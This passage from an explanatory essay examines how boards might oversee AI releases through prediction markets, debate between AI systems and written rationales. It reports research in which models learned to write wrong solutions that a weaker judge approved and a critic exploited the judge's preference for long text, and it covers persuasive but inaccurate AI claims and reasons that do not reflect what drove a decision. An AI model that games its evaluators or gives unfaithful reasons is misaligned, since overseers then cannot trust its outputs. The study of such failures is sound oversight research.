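A forecaster could have exposed the mistake by saying, "We assume you will run the tests." The board can ask the forecasters in a pool what they assumed, but no one person sets a market price, so there is nobody to ask about it. The organiser could instead write a contract that covers only untested releases, but somebody would first have to realise that the tests mattered. And if the board almost never skipped the tests, nearly every bet would be refunded, so few people would trade.

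### Warnings that prevent the harm

No forecast can be accurate if the board responds to it in the wrong way. Suppose the directors decide to skip the tests whenever the price is below 3%. At a price of 2.1%, they skip them, so the price should have been 5.9%. At 5.9% they run the tests, so it should have been 2.1%. (A price of exactly 3% could be right, but only if the board then chose at random and ran the tests about 77% of the time.)

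Useful warnings have a similar problem. Suppose forecasters give each of 50 models a 20% chance of doing serious harm, and they are right about all of them. In response, the company adds safeguards that cut each risk to 2%. About one model does harm instead of ten, and the forecasters appear to have exaggerated the danger tenfold. Their expected Brier score is 0.052, worse than the 0.020 they would have got by saying 2%. But if they had said 2%, the company might not have added the safeguards. A board that picks forecasters by their scores could dismiss those whose warnings did the most good.

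Forecasters can partly avoid this by giving two figures, such as 20% without the safeguards and 2% with them, but events can test only the figure for what the company actually did.

The counterfactual oracle, the other design in Armstrong and O'Rorke's work on oracles, is another way to avoid this problem. The users leave its answer unread at random times and reward it only for its accuracy on those occasions, so its reward doesn't depend on how people react to the answer. The board could seal one forecast in twenty and score only those. The directors would then make one decision in twenty without seeing the forecast, even if it contained a warning.

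Reasons help a great deal here because people can check them even after acting on them. Suppose the forecasters say 20% because the model gives out working instructions for breaking into a power grid's control system. The company can confirm that the model did this before the safeguard and no longer does, which shows that the warning was justified even though the harm never happened.

### Information that arrives after the price

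In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that conditional prices can mislead, but he attributes the problem to new information that comes out after traders set a price and before somebody decides.

He was replying to an experiment that Dynomight devised and Bolton Bailey ran, described in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Traders bet on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, which has a 59% chance of being the case, or always lands tails. A day before trading closed, the organiser would reveal which way coin B lands. He would then flip whichever coin had the higher price and cancel the bets on the other.

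Before the reveal, coin A was slightly more likely than coin B to land heads. Yet traders bid B's price far above A's, because a bet on B could make money with almost no risk of losing any. If B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse, the organiser would flip A instead, and everyone who had bet on B would get their money back.

In that version, the prices were right by the time trading closed. Dynomight's second version removes this comfort. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser decides immediately and an equal chance that he reveals coin B, so the decision comes first half the time. Bets on B stand if the decision comes first, or if the reveal comes first and B is the heads coin. The correct price is therefore

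0.59/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74.

Someone who followed the prices would choose B at 74 cents over A at 60 cents and be slightly worse off. The mistake can be much larger, because by the same arithmetic B would still be priced above A if its chance of heads were only 43%.

Hanson agrees that following such prices naively would be a mistake. He advises decision-makers to avoid the sequence by announcing when they will decide, letting people with inside information trade, and pricing "wait" as a separate option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he adds that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information the prices don't reflect. He thinks serious distortions are rare, though he constructs an example in which the prices favour keeping a chief executive whom the company should dismiss.

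They may be less rare in AI oversight, because a company can keep testing a model until the day of release. The board could show traders every result, then read the price and decide at once. But it can't sensibly promise to ignore an alarming result that arrives the next morning. If traders expect the board to cancel the release after such a result, they will price the contract as if none will arrive, and the price will again be too low.

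A safety case is easier to correct for this because its writers can list the tests they had seen and the date they stopped, so the directors know what to add. A price also has a date, but nobody can tell how much of it already depends on results that haven't come in yet.

### Paying people to be honest

All of this assumes that traders bet on their real beliefs. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that traders may do better by lying when the decider always takes the best-priced option. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues use the example of a manager who wants to hire one of two developers to explain the problem.

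Market prices imply a 60% chance that developer A would finish a project on time and an 80% chance that developer B would. An expert believes the chances are 70% and 80%. If she corrects A's price honestly, the manager still hires B, and she earns nothing because her bets on A are cancelled and B's price was already right. But if she also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, whom she considers ten percentage points less likely to finish on time. Her false bets on B are then cancelled, and she gets paid for improving the forecast about A.

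For an AI release, the same incentive can reward people for hiding a danger. Suppose a contract on harm trades at 1 cent, the board will release the model if the price is below 3 cents, and one trader knows that the real risk is 50%. If she buys until the price passes 3 cents, the board withholds the model and she gets only a refund. If she stops just short of 3 cents, the board releases the model, and each contract she bought is worth 50 cents on average.

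Chen and colleagues found a way to restore honesty in 2011. The decider has to give every option some chance of being chosen, and divide the payment for the chosen option by that chance. Let d be the chance of choosing an option, and let s be the expected score of a forecast about it under a proper scoring rule. The forecaster's expected payment for that forecast is then

d × (s/d) = s.

The chance of an option being chosen cancels out of forecasters' expected payment, so they gain nothing by changing it and do best by being honest about every option. This holds for an expert who forecasts once, but someone who trades repeatedly can still gain by bluffing early on. There is also a proof that no method works without this randomness. If an option has no chance of being chosen, forecasts about it never affect anyone's payment, so nothing rewards honesty about it.

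To get honest forecasts this way, the board would sometimes have to release a model that traders considered dangerous. If traders put the risk of harm at 50%, a 1% chance of releasing the model creates a risk of 0.5%, five times the board's original threshold of 0.1%. To stay within that threshold, the board could release at most one such model in 500, and it would have to multiply the payments on that one by 500. If the organiser could ordinarily lose up to $10,000 on the scores, it could now lose up to $5 million. The maximum loss grows without limit as the chance of release shrinks.

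Money is a smaller obstacle than having to justify a random choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) calls random choice inefficient, which is a fair description when it occasionally leads to hiring the wrong developer. But a board that released a model it believed to be dangerous would have to tell the victims that a random number generator had picked it. No account of what the public is owed would accept that explanation, and neither would most people who care only about outcomes.

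Hanson suggests a less disruptive form of randomness, which is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise approve. An AI company could tolerate holding back one acceptable model in twenty. But this improves the estimate of what happens without the change, while the board needs the estimate of what happens after release. Hanson acknowledges that the second estimate could still be biased.

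Random checks are much more useful when they do no harm. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes bets on whether scientific findings would hold up if someone repeated the studies. Repeating them all would cost too much, so the proposed rule gives each study, for example, a 5% chance of being repeated and multiplies the payments on the selected studies by twenty. Overseers could copy this by asking forecasters what a thorough outside evaluation would find, then commissioning one for a random 5% of models before release. They would get honest forecasts of test results but still need an argument connecting those results to harm.

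Organisers could also pay traders according to other traders' forecasts, which avoids waiting for outcomes. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such self-resolving markets are truthful only if all traders start from the same prior beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. That assumption seems very unlikely to hold for AI risk, where the groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up gave estimates of 0.12% and 20%.

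### How often people manipulate prices

Real traders may manipulate markets less than the theory allows. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) set up two urns, each with either 32 or 68 black balls out of 100. A decider who wanted to draw a black ball used market prices to help choose an urn. The traders, recruited online, knew what was in both urns and earned money only from bets on the chosen one.

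Traders manipulated prices only when they were alone with an automated market maker and the decision followed the prices exactly or almost exactly. When a second trader took part, the manipulation disappeared, because neither trader could be sure of making the last trade. The random rule, which should have made people more honest, led to more wrong decisions than choosing the best-priced urn.

This is encouraging for ordinary company markets, but the traders earned about $2.50 each and didn't care which urn the decider chose, whereas people with a stake in an AI release would care very much about the decision. Chen, Gao and colleagues show in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* that such a stake can damage a market under some conditions, partly because participants stop trusting one another's trades.

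Experiments have had mixed results on whether traders with an outside stake can distort a market's prices. Teschner and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Hanson and others in which manipulators failed to distort prices, and a 2013 experiment by Cary Deck and others in which they succeeded and fooled the people watching the market. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf found that markets are very hard to manipulate when they have many traders with limited wealth. A market on one company's unreleased model would probably have few traders, and the company might be one of them.

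Suppose the real risk is 2% and the company wants the price at 0.1 cents. It offers to sell any number of contracts at that price, losing an average of 1.9 cents on each. If other traders buy 100,000 contracts, the expected loss is $1,900, which is trivial beside the revenue from a major release. If pushing the price back up would cancel the release, no trader wants to be the one who does it, because the traders' bets would be cancelled too. This weakens the usual defence of markets, which is that a false price attracts better-informed traders who correct it.

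Blocking a release costs even less. A rival could buy contracts until the price passed the threshold, wait for the board to withhold the model, and collect a full refund. If the rival had to give a reason, it would need to make a specific claim about the model, which the safety team could check.

A price can also move because people can make money from the price itself. Abhijnan Rej, writing for the Lowy Institute, describes a market on whether Christ would return by the end of 2026. Its price jumped in February after a second market opened on which way the first would move. If regulators announced a price threshold for AI releases, people could bet on whether the price would cross it, and some of them would have enough money to push it across.

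### Trading on secrets

People with secret information have made money on several prediction markets, and some cases involve AI companies. By early 2026, OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on markets such as Polymarket, according to a WIRED report excerpted in Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data company Unusual Whales used signs such as account age and bet size to flag 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades around OpenAI events since March 2023. ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a Google security engineer with using inside information to make more than $1 million on bets about what people were searching for.

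The evidence on military secrets is more extensive. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 12,355 Polymarket accounts that had bet on unlikely events and identified 152 suspicious ones in military markets. *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets* (Gillison, 2026) reports that other traders copied these accounts' trades, which raises the concern that foreign adversaries could also read the trades. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) describes charges against a soldier accused of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would be captured. At those figures, he would have paid roughly 8 cents or less for each dollar he won.

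Suspicious trades don't prove insider trading, however. In October 2025, Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. A year later, the New York Times raised questions about a trader's winning bets on US Senate races. Abrams (2026) examined the trader's wider history in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* and found that it suggested other explanations.

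Insider trading can make a price more accurate, and Hanson's solution to biased conditional prices relies on it. He would allow trading by the people who know what the board knows, but an AI company's own rules forbid those people to trade. An internal market could let them trade without revealing secrets. But an engineer who can delay a release could then bet on a delay and cause one. Employees without access to the test results might also stop trading, because they would expect to lose to colleagues with access.

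Even an accurate leak reaches the board only as a price, without the evidence behind it. Rej points out that American intelligence analysts must state how confident they are in the evidence behind a probability. Nobody can do that for a price, because traders don't reveal whether they are acting on a secret or a rumour. If the price of contracts on harm doubles overnight, the directors know only that someone has bought them. An employee who had seen a failed test could have told the directors which test it was, but has a financial incentive to keep quiet until after buying.

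Rej's best example is a pair of space shuttle disasters. Within hours of the Challenger explosion in 1986, shares in the contractor Morton Thiokol fell by about 12%. Much later, a commission blamed a part the company had made, and two researchers who studied the episode never discovered how traders had identified the right company. When a second shuttle was lost in 2003, shares in the company that then owned Thiokol quickly fell too, although its parts weren't at fault. Nobody could tell from the price alone, on the day of either disaster, whether the traders had guessed correctly.

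### Adjusting a system until its risk score falls

Developers don't have to touch the forecast to spoil it, because they can work on the system that the forecast is about. In the earlier example, the tests stop 80% of dangerous models, so a dangerous model passes 20% of the time. Suppose that whenever a model fails, the company makes small changes and tests it again. If the changes leave the danger as it was and each attempt is an independent draw, a dangerous model gets through within n attempts with probability

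1 − 0.8ⁿ.

That is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. The risk of harm given release rises from 2.1% to 4.4%, then 5.4%, which is nearly as high as with no tests. A forecaster who saw only the final pass would still estimate the risk at 2.1%.

These figures are illustrative, and real attempts wouldn't be independent. A model that failed for an obvious reason would probably keep failing until somebody fixed it, and if the changes really fix the problem, the company should retest. But a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the company removed the danger or got lucky on the seventh try.

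The board could ask for a record of what changed between attempts, ask how many attempts there were, or have an outside evaluator hold back some tests to use once at the end. None of these requires a full argument for safety. Asking for such an argument would help only up to a point, since a company can also keep rewriting it until the directors stop objecting.

### AI forecasters and causal questions

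AI forecasters avoid some of these problems, because they don't need a payout and anyone can ask them about options nobody will choose. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts. But Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to a year later expected gradual improvement. They thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and wouldn't guess whether they were better or worse than an average smart person. The institute expects to have a better measurement within a few months.

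A good conditional forecaster would still have given the board 2.1%. To get the causal figure, someone has to split the question by whatever else influences the decision, then put the pieces back together in the right proportions. For the board, the relevant factor is whether the model is dangerous:

risk of releasing = Σ P(harm given release and type) × P(type).

With the original proportions of 90% safe and 10% dangerous models, this gives 5.9%. The misleading figure of 2.1% comes from using the proportions among models that pass the tests, which are about 97.8% safe and 2.2% dangerous.

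Real decisions depend on many such factors. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human pool, though an AI system could handle them at some expense. At least one company tries something like this, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The method corrects only for factors on the list. Here the stated list is itself a kind of reason, and a director who knows about the tests could notice that they are missing from it.

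Causal forecasts are difficult to check because the world runs only once. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, then replay it many times with and without one change. The difference in how often an outcome occurs is the true effect of the change, which they can compare directly with an AI system's forecast.

No results are available yet. Alexander suggests that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in the game and in the real world, which would make the game a useful first test. It could test whether a system can separate the effect of a decision from the circumstances that led to it. But if the players never see the forecasts, the game can't measure how accurate the system would be once companies had adapted to its answers.

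## Whether arguments lead an overseer to the truth

A written reason would have helped the board with several of these problems. But reasons are useful only if they tend to lead readers to the truth. The best evidence comes from debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In most experiments, judges are more accurate after hearing two sides than after hearing one, but there is much less evidence that they are more accurate than someone who simply accepts a good source's answer.

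### How debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

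In their example, two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. Nobody has compared the beaches or the price of flights. The judge had to assess only the point about passports, because the debaters expected it to decide the question.

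The method rests on the claim that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each system does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can.

For example, suppose Alice gives a false figure for the number of primes below about a billion. Bob asks her for separate figures for the lower and upper halves of the range, which must add up to her total. Because the total is wrong, at least one of the new figures must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half. They keep halving the range until, after 30 rounds, only one number is left. The judge can easily check whether that number is prime, and so finds that Alice's figure is wrong. In theory, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

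The theory assumes ideal debaters, but Irving and colleagues also ran a small practical test in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4% of the time without a debate, and 88.9% of the time when two agents arguing for different digits chose which pixels to reveal. The agents could pick misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. Debate needs some such guarantee, because two people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees it.

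### Errors that neither side can find

Bob catches Alice in the prime-counting debate only if he knows which half of the range contains her lie. If she keeps the lie in one half each round and he has to guess which, his chance of following it through all 30 rounds is about one in a billion. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original theory let the honest debater do an exponential amount of computing. They designed debates that the honest side can win with a realistic amount, even against an opponent with far more.

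Researchers who tested debate with human debaters had already found a related problem, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. In debates about physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false, but could say only that some step must be wrong.

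Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which unless they can factor the number. Barnes and Christiano accept that a judge might see through this argument, because testing for primes is so much easier than factoring. They found no such clue in the physics debates, where an honest argument could also be long and depend on every step.

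The board has the same difficulty with its forty pages. Suppose the safety case has 400 steps and, if it is flawed, exactly one step is wrong. Directors who check 20 steps at random have a 5% chance of finding the error. Finding nothing is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely if the case is sound as if it is flawed. The board needs that ratio to be about 20, which would require checking 380 of the 400 steps.

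Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could verify step by step. Their confidence may depend on concepts and instincts that took years to acquire. This is one of the better reasons to take unexplained signals seriously, since an overseer that accepted only arguments it could check would lose much of what its experts know.

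*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover can then dispute an estimate, and the debate moves on to that claim. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and the estimator knows that one is false but not which. It can answer 99% for every step, which implies one error in total, so the argument fails. The prover can gain from a dispute only if it can tell which estimates are too high or too low, and it can't do that if it can't find the error either.

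The guarantee assumes limits on what the prover can compute and that the correct answer has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small errors in the probabilities of its steps. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps isn't stable. If a dishonest estimator rates each true step at 99% instead of 100%, and the steps are independent, the estimated probability that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover would then have to win a dispute over a single percentage point. A safety case with several safeguards, each sufficient on its own, suits the method better than one that fails if a single claim is false.

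### Stories that the judge couldn't read

The first experiments with human debaters found that debate didn't make judges more accurate, but a later one found that it did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the reasons the later experiment's researchers gave for the difference: their debates lasted until the judge chose to stop, the judge could ask questions, and the judge couldn't read any of the text under discussion.

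*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate between AIs on questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Two debaters with access to the story argued for different answers and could quote from it, and a program checked that the quotations were real. The judge saw only the debate. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge can question a single AI that argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

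| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. In one version of the debate, they answered 65% of the questions with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those answers were correct. AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when consultants were.

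But the board would be comparing an argument with a signal, not with an unaided guess. GPT-4-Turbo, the model behind the strongest debaters, was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story before answering. The question sets differed somewhat, but a person who accepted that model's answers without seeing anything else would probably have done a little better than the judges who read debates, who were right 88% of the time. The judges' result is still impressive because they didn't know which debater to trust. Someone who accepts a bare answer has to assume that the model is giving its honest opinion.

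Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used only AI judges but added questions, such as mathematics and logic problems, on which the judge had the same information as the debaters. When only the debaters could read the source text, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than alone, though not as well as when it could read the text itself. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and Gemini Pro 1.5 got worse when it judged debates between copies of itself. Much of the earlier success therefore seems to have come from giving the judge evidence it lacked.

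Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that argued for the answer it had chosen, which is closer to how people normally use AI. The consultant chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, and judges were more accurate on those questions after hearing it than after a debate in which one side defended its own choice. But across question types, judges were much worse at noticing a wrong choice after hearing the consultant than after hearing the debate.

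### Contested claims and unfamiliar subjects

More recent experiments have used questions on which people already hold beliefs. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a single consultant argued one side. The Brier score for their confidence, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one consultant. The second score is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

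The consultant did badly largely because the researchers assigned its side at random. Their figures imply that people were right about 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it didn't. If people responded in the same way to a consultant that was right a share r of the time, their accuracy would be

0.84r + 0.37(1 − r),

which is higher than the 70.1% from debate once r is above about 70%. Someone who heard no arguments and always accepted the consultant's answer would overtake the debate at about the same point. So on these claims, debate was better than a poor source and worse than a fairly good one.

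*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know about. About half the participants started with a false belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each participant judged one case. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A consultancy with the same model did not significantly change accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

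That is a clear improvement, but 57.6% is not far above a coin toss. Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the debaters, answered about 85% of the questions correctly without debate. A person who copied its answers would have done far better than the people who read the debates. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

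None of these experiments had a separate group of people who saw only an AI's answer or its confidence, so the comparisons with a bare signal are estimates. (The study of law-school logic questions and visual puzzles, described earlier, did include such groups. Explanations helped on the logic questions and not on the puzzles.)

### What a critic adds

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic's argument helps AI judges. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The strong model also played the critic, who could agree or disagree with the solution. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions and has a maximum of 1. In one pairing of models, the judge scored 0.661 when it saw only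 the solution and 0.846 when it also saw the critic's opening statement. With simpler instructions, the solution-only score rose to 0.746 and the other barely changed, so part of the gap came from the wording of the prompt.

Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less for itself once a critic had spoken. One judge verified the solution in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

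Extra rounds of rebuttal changed almost nothing. Where the critic helped, the judge's accuracy ended up within three percentage points of the critic's. An overseer who already knew how accurate the critic was could therefore have taken its verdict of "right" or "wrong" and ignored its reasons. The reasons matter more when nobody has measured the critic's accuracy. For example, if a critic supplies an input that makes a program fail, the overseer can confirm the failure by running the program, without knowing the critic's record.

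Arguments may also help keep a judge accurate while a system is learning to win its approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, approved its solution. The model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. When the researchers added a critic rewarded for getting solutions rejected, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up through much more training. Without the critic, the judge's score had become less accurate, much as a risk estimate does when a company learns to satisfy it.

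The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards longer text, and in early runs it won almost every time by writing at great length. The researchers solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but they acknowledge that the limit can stop a critic from properly explaining a real error.

### Arguing against voting

A board with several advisers could have them argue or just count their votes. AI researchers also use the word "debate" for an arrangement without a judge, in which several models read one another's answers and revise their own. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separates the benefit of this discussion from the benefit of having more answers, and finds that voting accounted for most of the improvement that people had credited to debate. On seven sets of questions, one small model averaged 72.1% by itself, and a majority vote without discussion averaged 76.9%. For another model,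 the figures were 62.0% and 72.4%.

Carro and colleagues also found that reading a debate improved accuracy, but discussing it afterwards added little. When the researchers combined people's separate answers by majority vote, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before reading the debate and 62.5% after. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In the groups that then discussed the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

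Discussion among copies of one AI model could favour the wrong answer. In panels of three, a judge that was right but outnumbered gave up the correct answer 26% of the time, while one that was wrong and outnumbered adopted it 18% of the time. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges switched to the correct answer more often than they abandoned it.

Votes can also mislead, because the models in the majority may share a mistake. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026), three different models discussed questions, and when they disagreed, the minority was right about a quarter of the time. A small statistical program trained on features of the discussions caught some of these cases, and it was right 81% of the time when it overruled the majority. A language model that judged when to overrule the majority did more harm than good. Here, patterns in the models' behavior were a better guide than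 a reader's opinion of their arguments.

Discussion has done much better among people estimating quantities. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 5,180 people in an auditorium estimated figures such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, and then many of them formed groups of five and had a minute to agree on each answer. The average of all the individual answers had 52% less error than individual estimates. Averaging the answers of 280 groups cut the remaining error by about half, and the average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 individual answers.

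The groups most often reported that they had "shared arguments and reasoned together", according to Delaware Public Media. A 2025 follow-up, listed in Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, attributes the benefit to groups breaking a problem into parts. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, a group might compare it with a building whose number of floors somebody knows, then estimate the height of one floor.

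Keeping the groups apart probably mattered too. Mercier and Claidière explain in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* that averaging relies on diverse and independent opinions, and discussion tends to reduce both. Members of one group influence each other, but separate groups can still make different mistakes. The board could copy this by dividing its forecasters into groups of five, having each group agree on an estimate, and combining the estimates. It shouldn't expect the same improvement as with trivia questions, because somebody in the group may partly know those answers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, four months of argument barely changed what people thought about AI.

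### Arguments that persuade without being true

In a debate, an opponent has a reason to attack a false argument, but most people who read an argument from an AI hear from only one system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. The board is in much the same position when it reads the forty pages, because nobody is assigned to argue the other side. In consultancies between people, consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

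Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far conversations with AI changed the political opinions of nearly 77,000 people and checked the accuracy of the models' claims. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but the training methods and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A director who is impressed by the number of facts in a safety case could likewise be persuaded by inaccurate claims.

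People who aren't sure of an answer seem to have little defence against false arguments. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI systems were as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones if people had low confidence in their own view. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead. But 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence was a poor guide to who needed protection. True claims also had a smaller persuasive advantage over false ones when an AI did the persuading than when a person did.

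*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour. This helps the honest side in a debate if the model favours the true answer, but it would equally help a model that is sincerely mistaken. The experiment can't show which happens more often, because its questions were subjective and had no correct answers.

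### Questions that favour argument

Argument works best when one side can settle a question by producing something the judge can check, such as a passage in a story or an input that makes a program fail. It also helps more when the source has no track record or may want to mislead, because the judge can check a quotation without trusting the source. Argument works less well when the answer depends on weighing many small pieces of evidence, as it does in most forecasts. If a source has a good track record on such questions, a judge who overrules it after reading arguments will probably do worse than one who accepts its answer.

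A critic who thinks a model is dangerous may be able to prove it with one example. If the model gives working instructions for attacking a power grid, an outside evaluator can test them. Someone who thinks the model is safe has to show that no such example exists, and no single finding can do that. The board would therefore probably learn more from paying a second team to look for flaws in the safety case than from asking the safety team for another forty pages. The second team would need the same access to the model as the safety team, and the board should pay only for flaws that someone else can confirm.

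If the critics find no fatal flaw, how strongly that supports the safety case depends on how often they catch such flaws. If they catch 95% of fatal flaws and never raise a false alarm, they are twenty times as likely to find nothing in a sound case as in a fatally flawed one, which is about the ratio the board needs. If they catch only half, they are twice as likely. The board could estimate the catch rate by planting errors in old safety cases and counting how many the critics find, which would give the critics a track record of their own.

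## Whether the reasons given are the real ones

When a critic finds a fatal flaw in a safety case, the board doesn't need to know what made the critic look there, because the flaw is evidence that anyone can check. But people also treat a reason as a report of what caused an answer, and use it to predict the next answer. This works only if the reason is faithful, meaning that it reports what really produced the answer.

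Suppose an AI reviewer recommends releasing a model and gives as its reason that the model refused all 500 dangerous requests in a test. The safety team reruns the test and gets the same result, so the stated reason is sound. The directors now expect the reviewer to object if the next model fails, so they stop reading the test results themselves. But if the recommendation actually depended on how professional the test report looked, the reviewer will recommend the next model even if it fails, as long as its report looks professional.

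Hospitals have a similar problem with AI systems that match patients to clinical trials. A system might reject a patient and give low kidney function as the reason, and her doctor might confirm that the trial excludes such patients. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a test of whether the decision depends on such reasons. The researchers edited rejected patients' records so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the systems again. The decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the system. A clinician who audited a sample of the edits found about 80% valid. Even if the systems were right to reject the patient again after every faulty edit, the range would rise only to about 33% to 81%.

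The researchers also built a system whose reasons are faithful by design. A language model translates the trial's rules and the patient's record into logical formulas, and a separate program uses them to work out the decision and the smallest change that would reverse it. The translation can still contain mistakes, but the system scored higher than the competing systems on both sets of test cases. The method suits trials because they have written entry criteria, which release decisions lack.

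### What people say about their own choices

People are often wrong about why they did something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who heard about an experiment tended to name the same causes as the people who had taken part. They concluded that people explain their choices mainly by drawing on general ideas about what makes a choice reasonable, which outsiders share.

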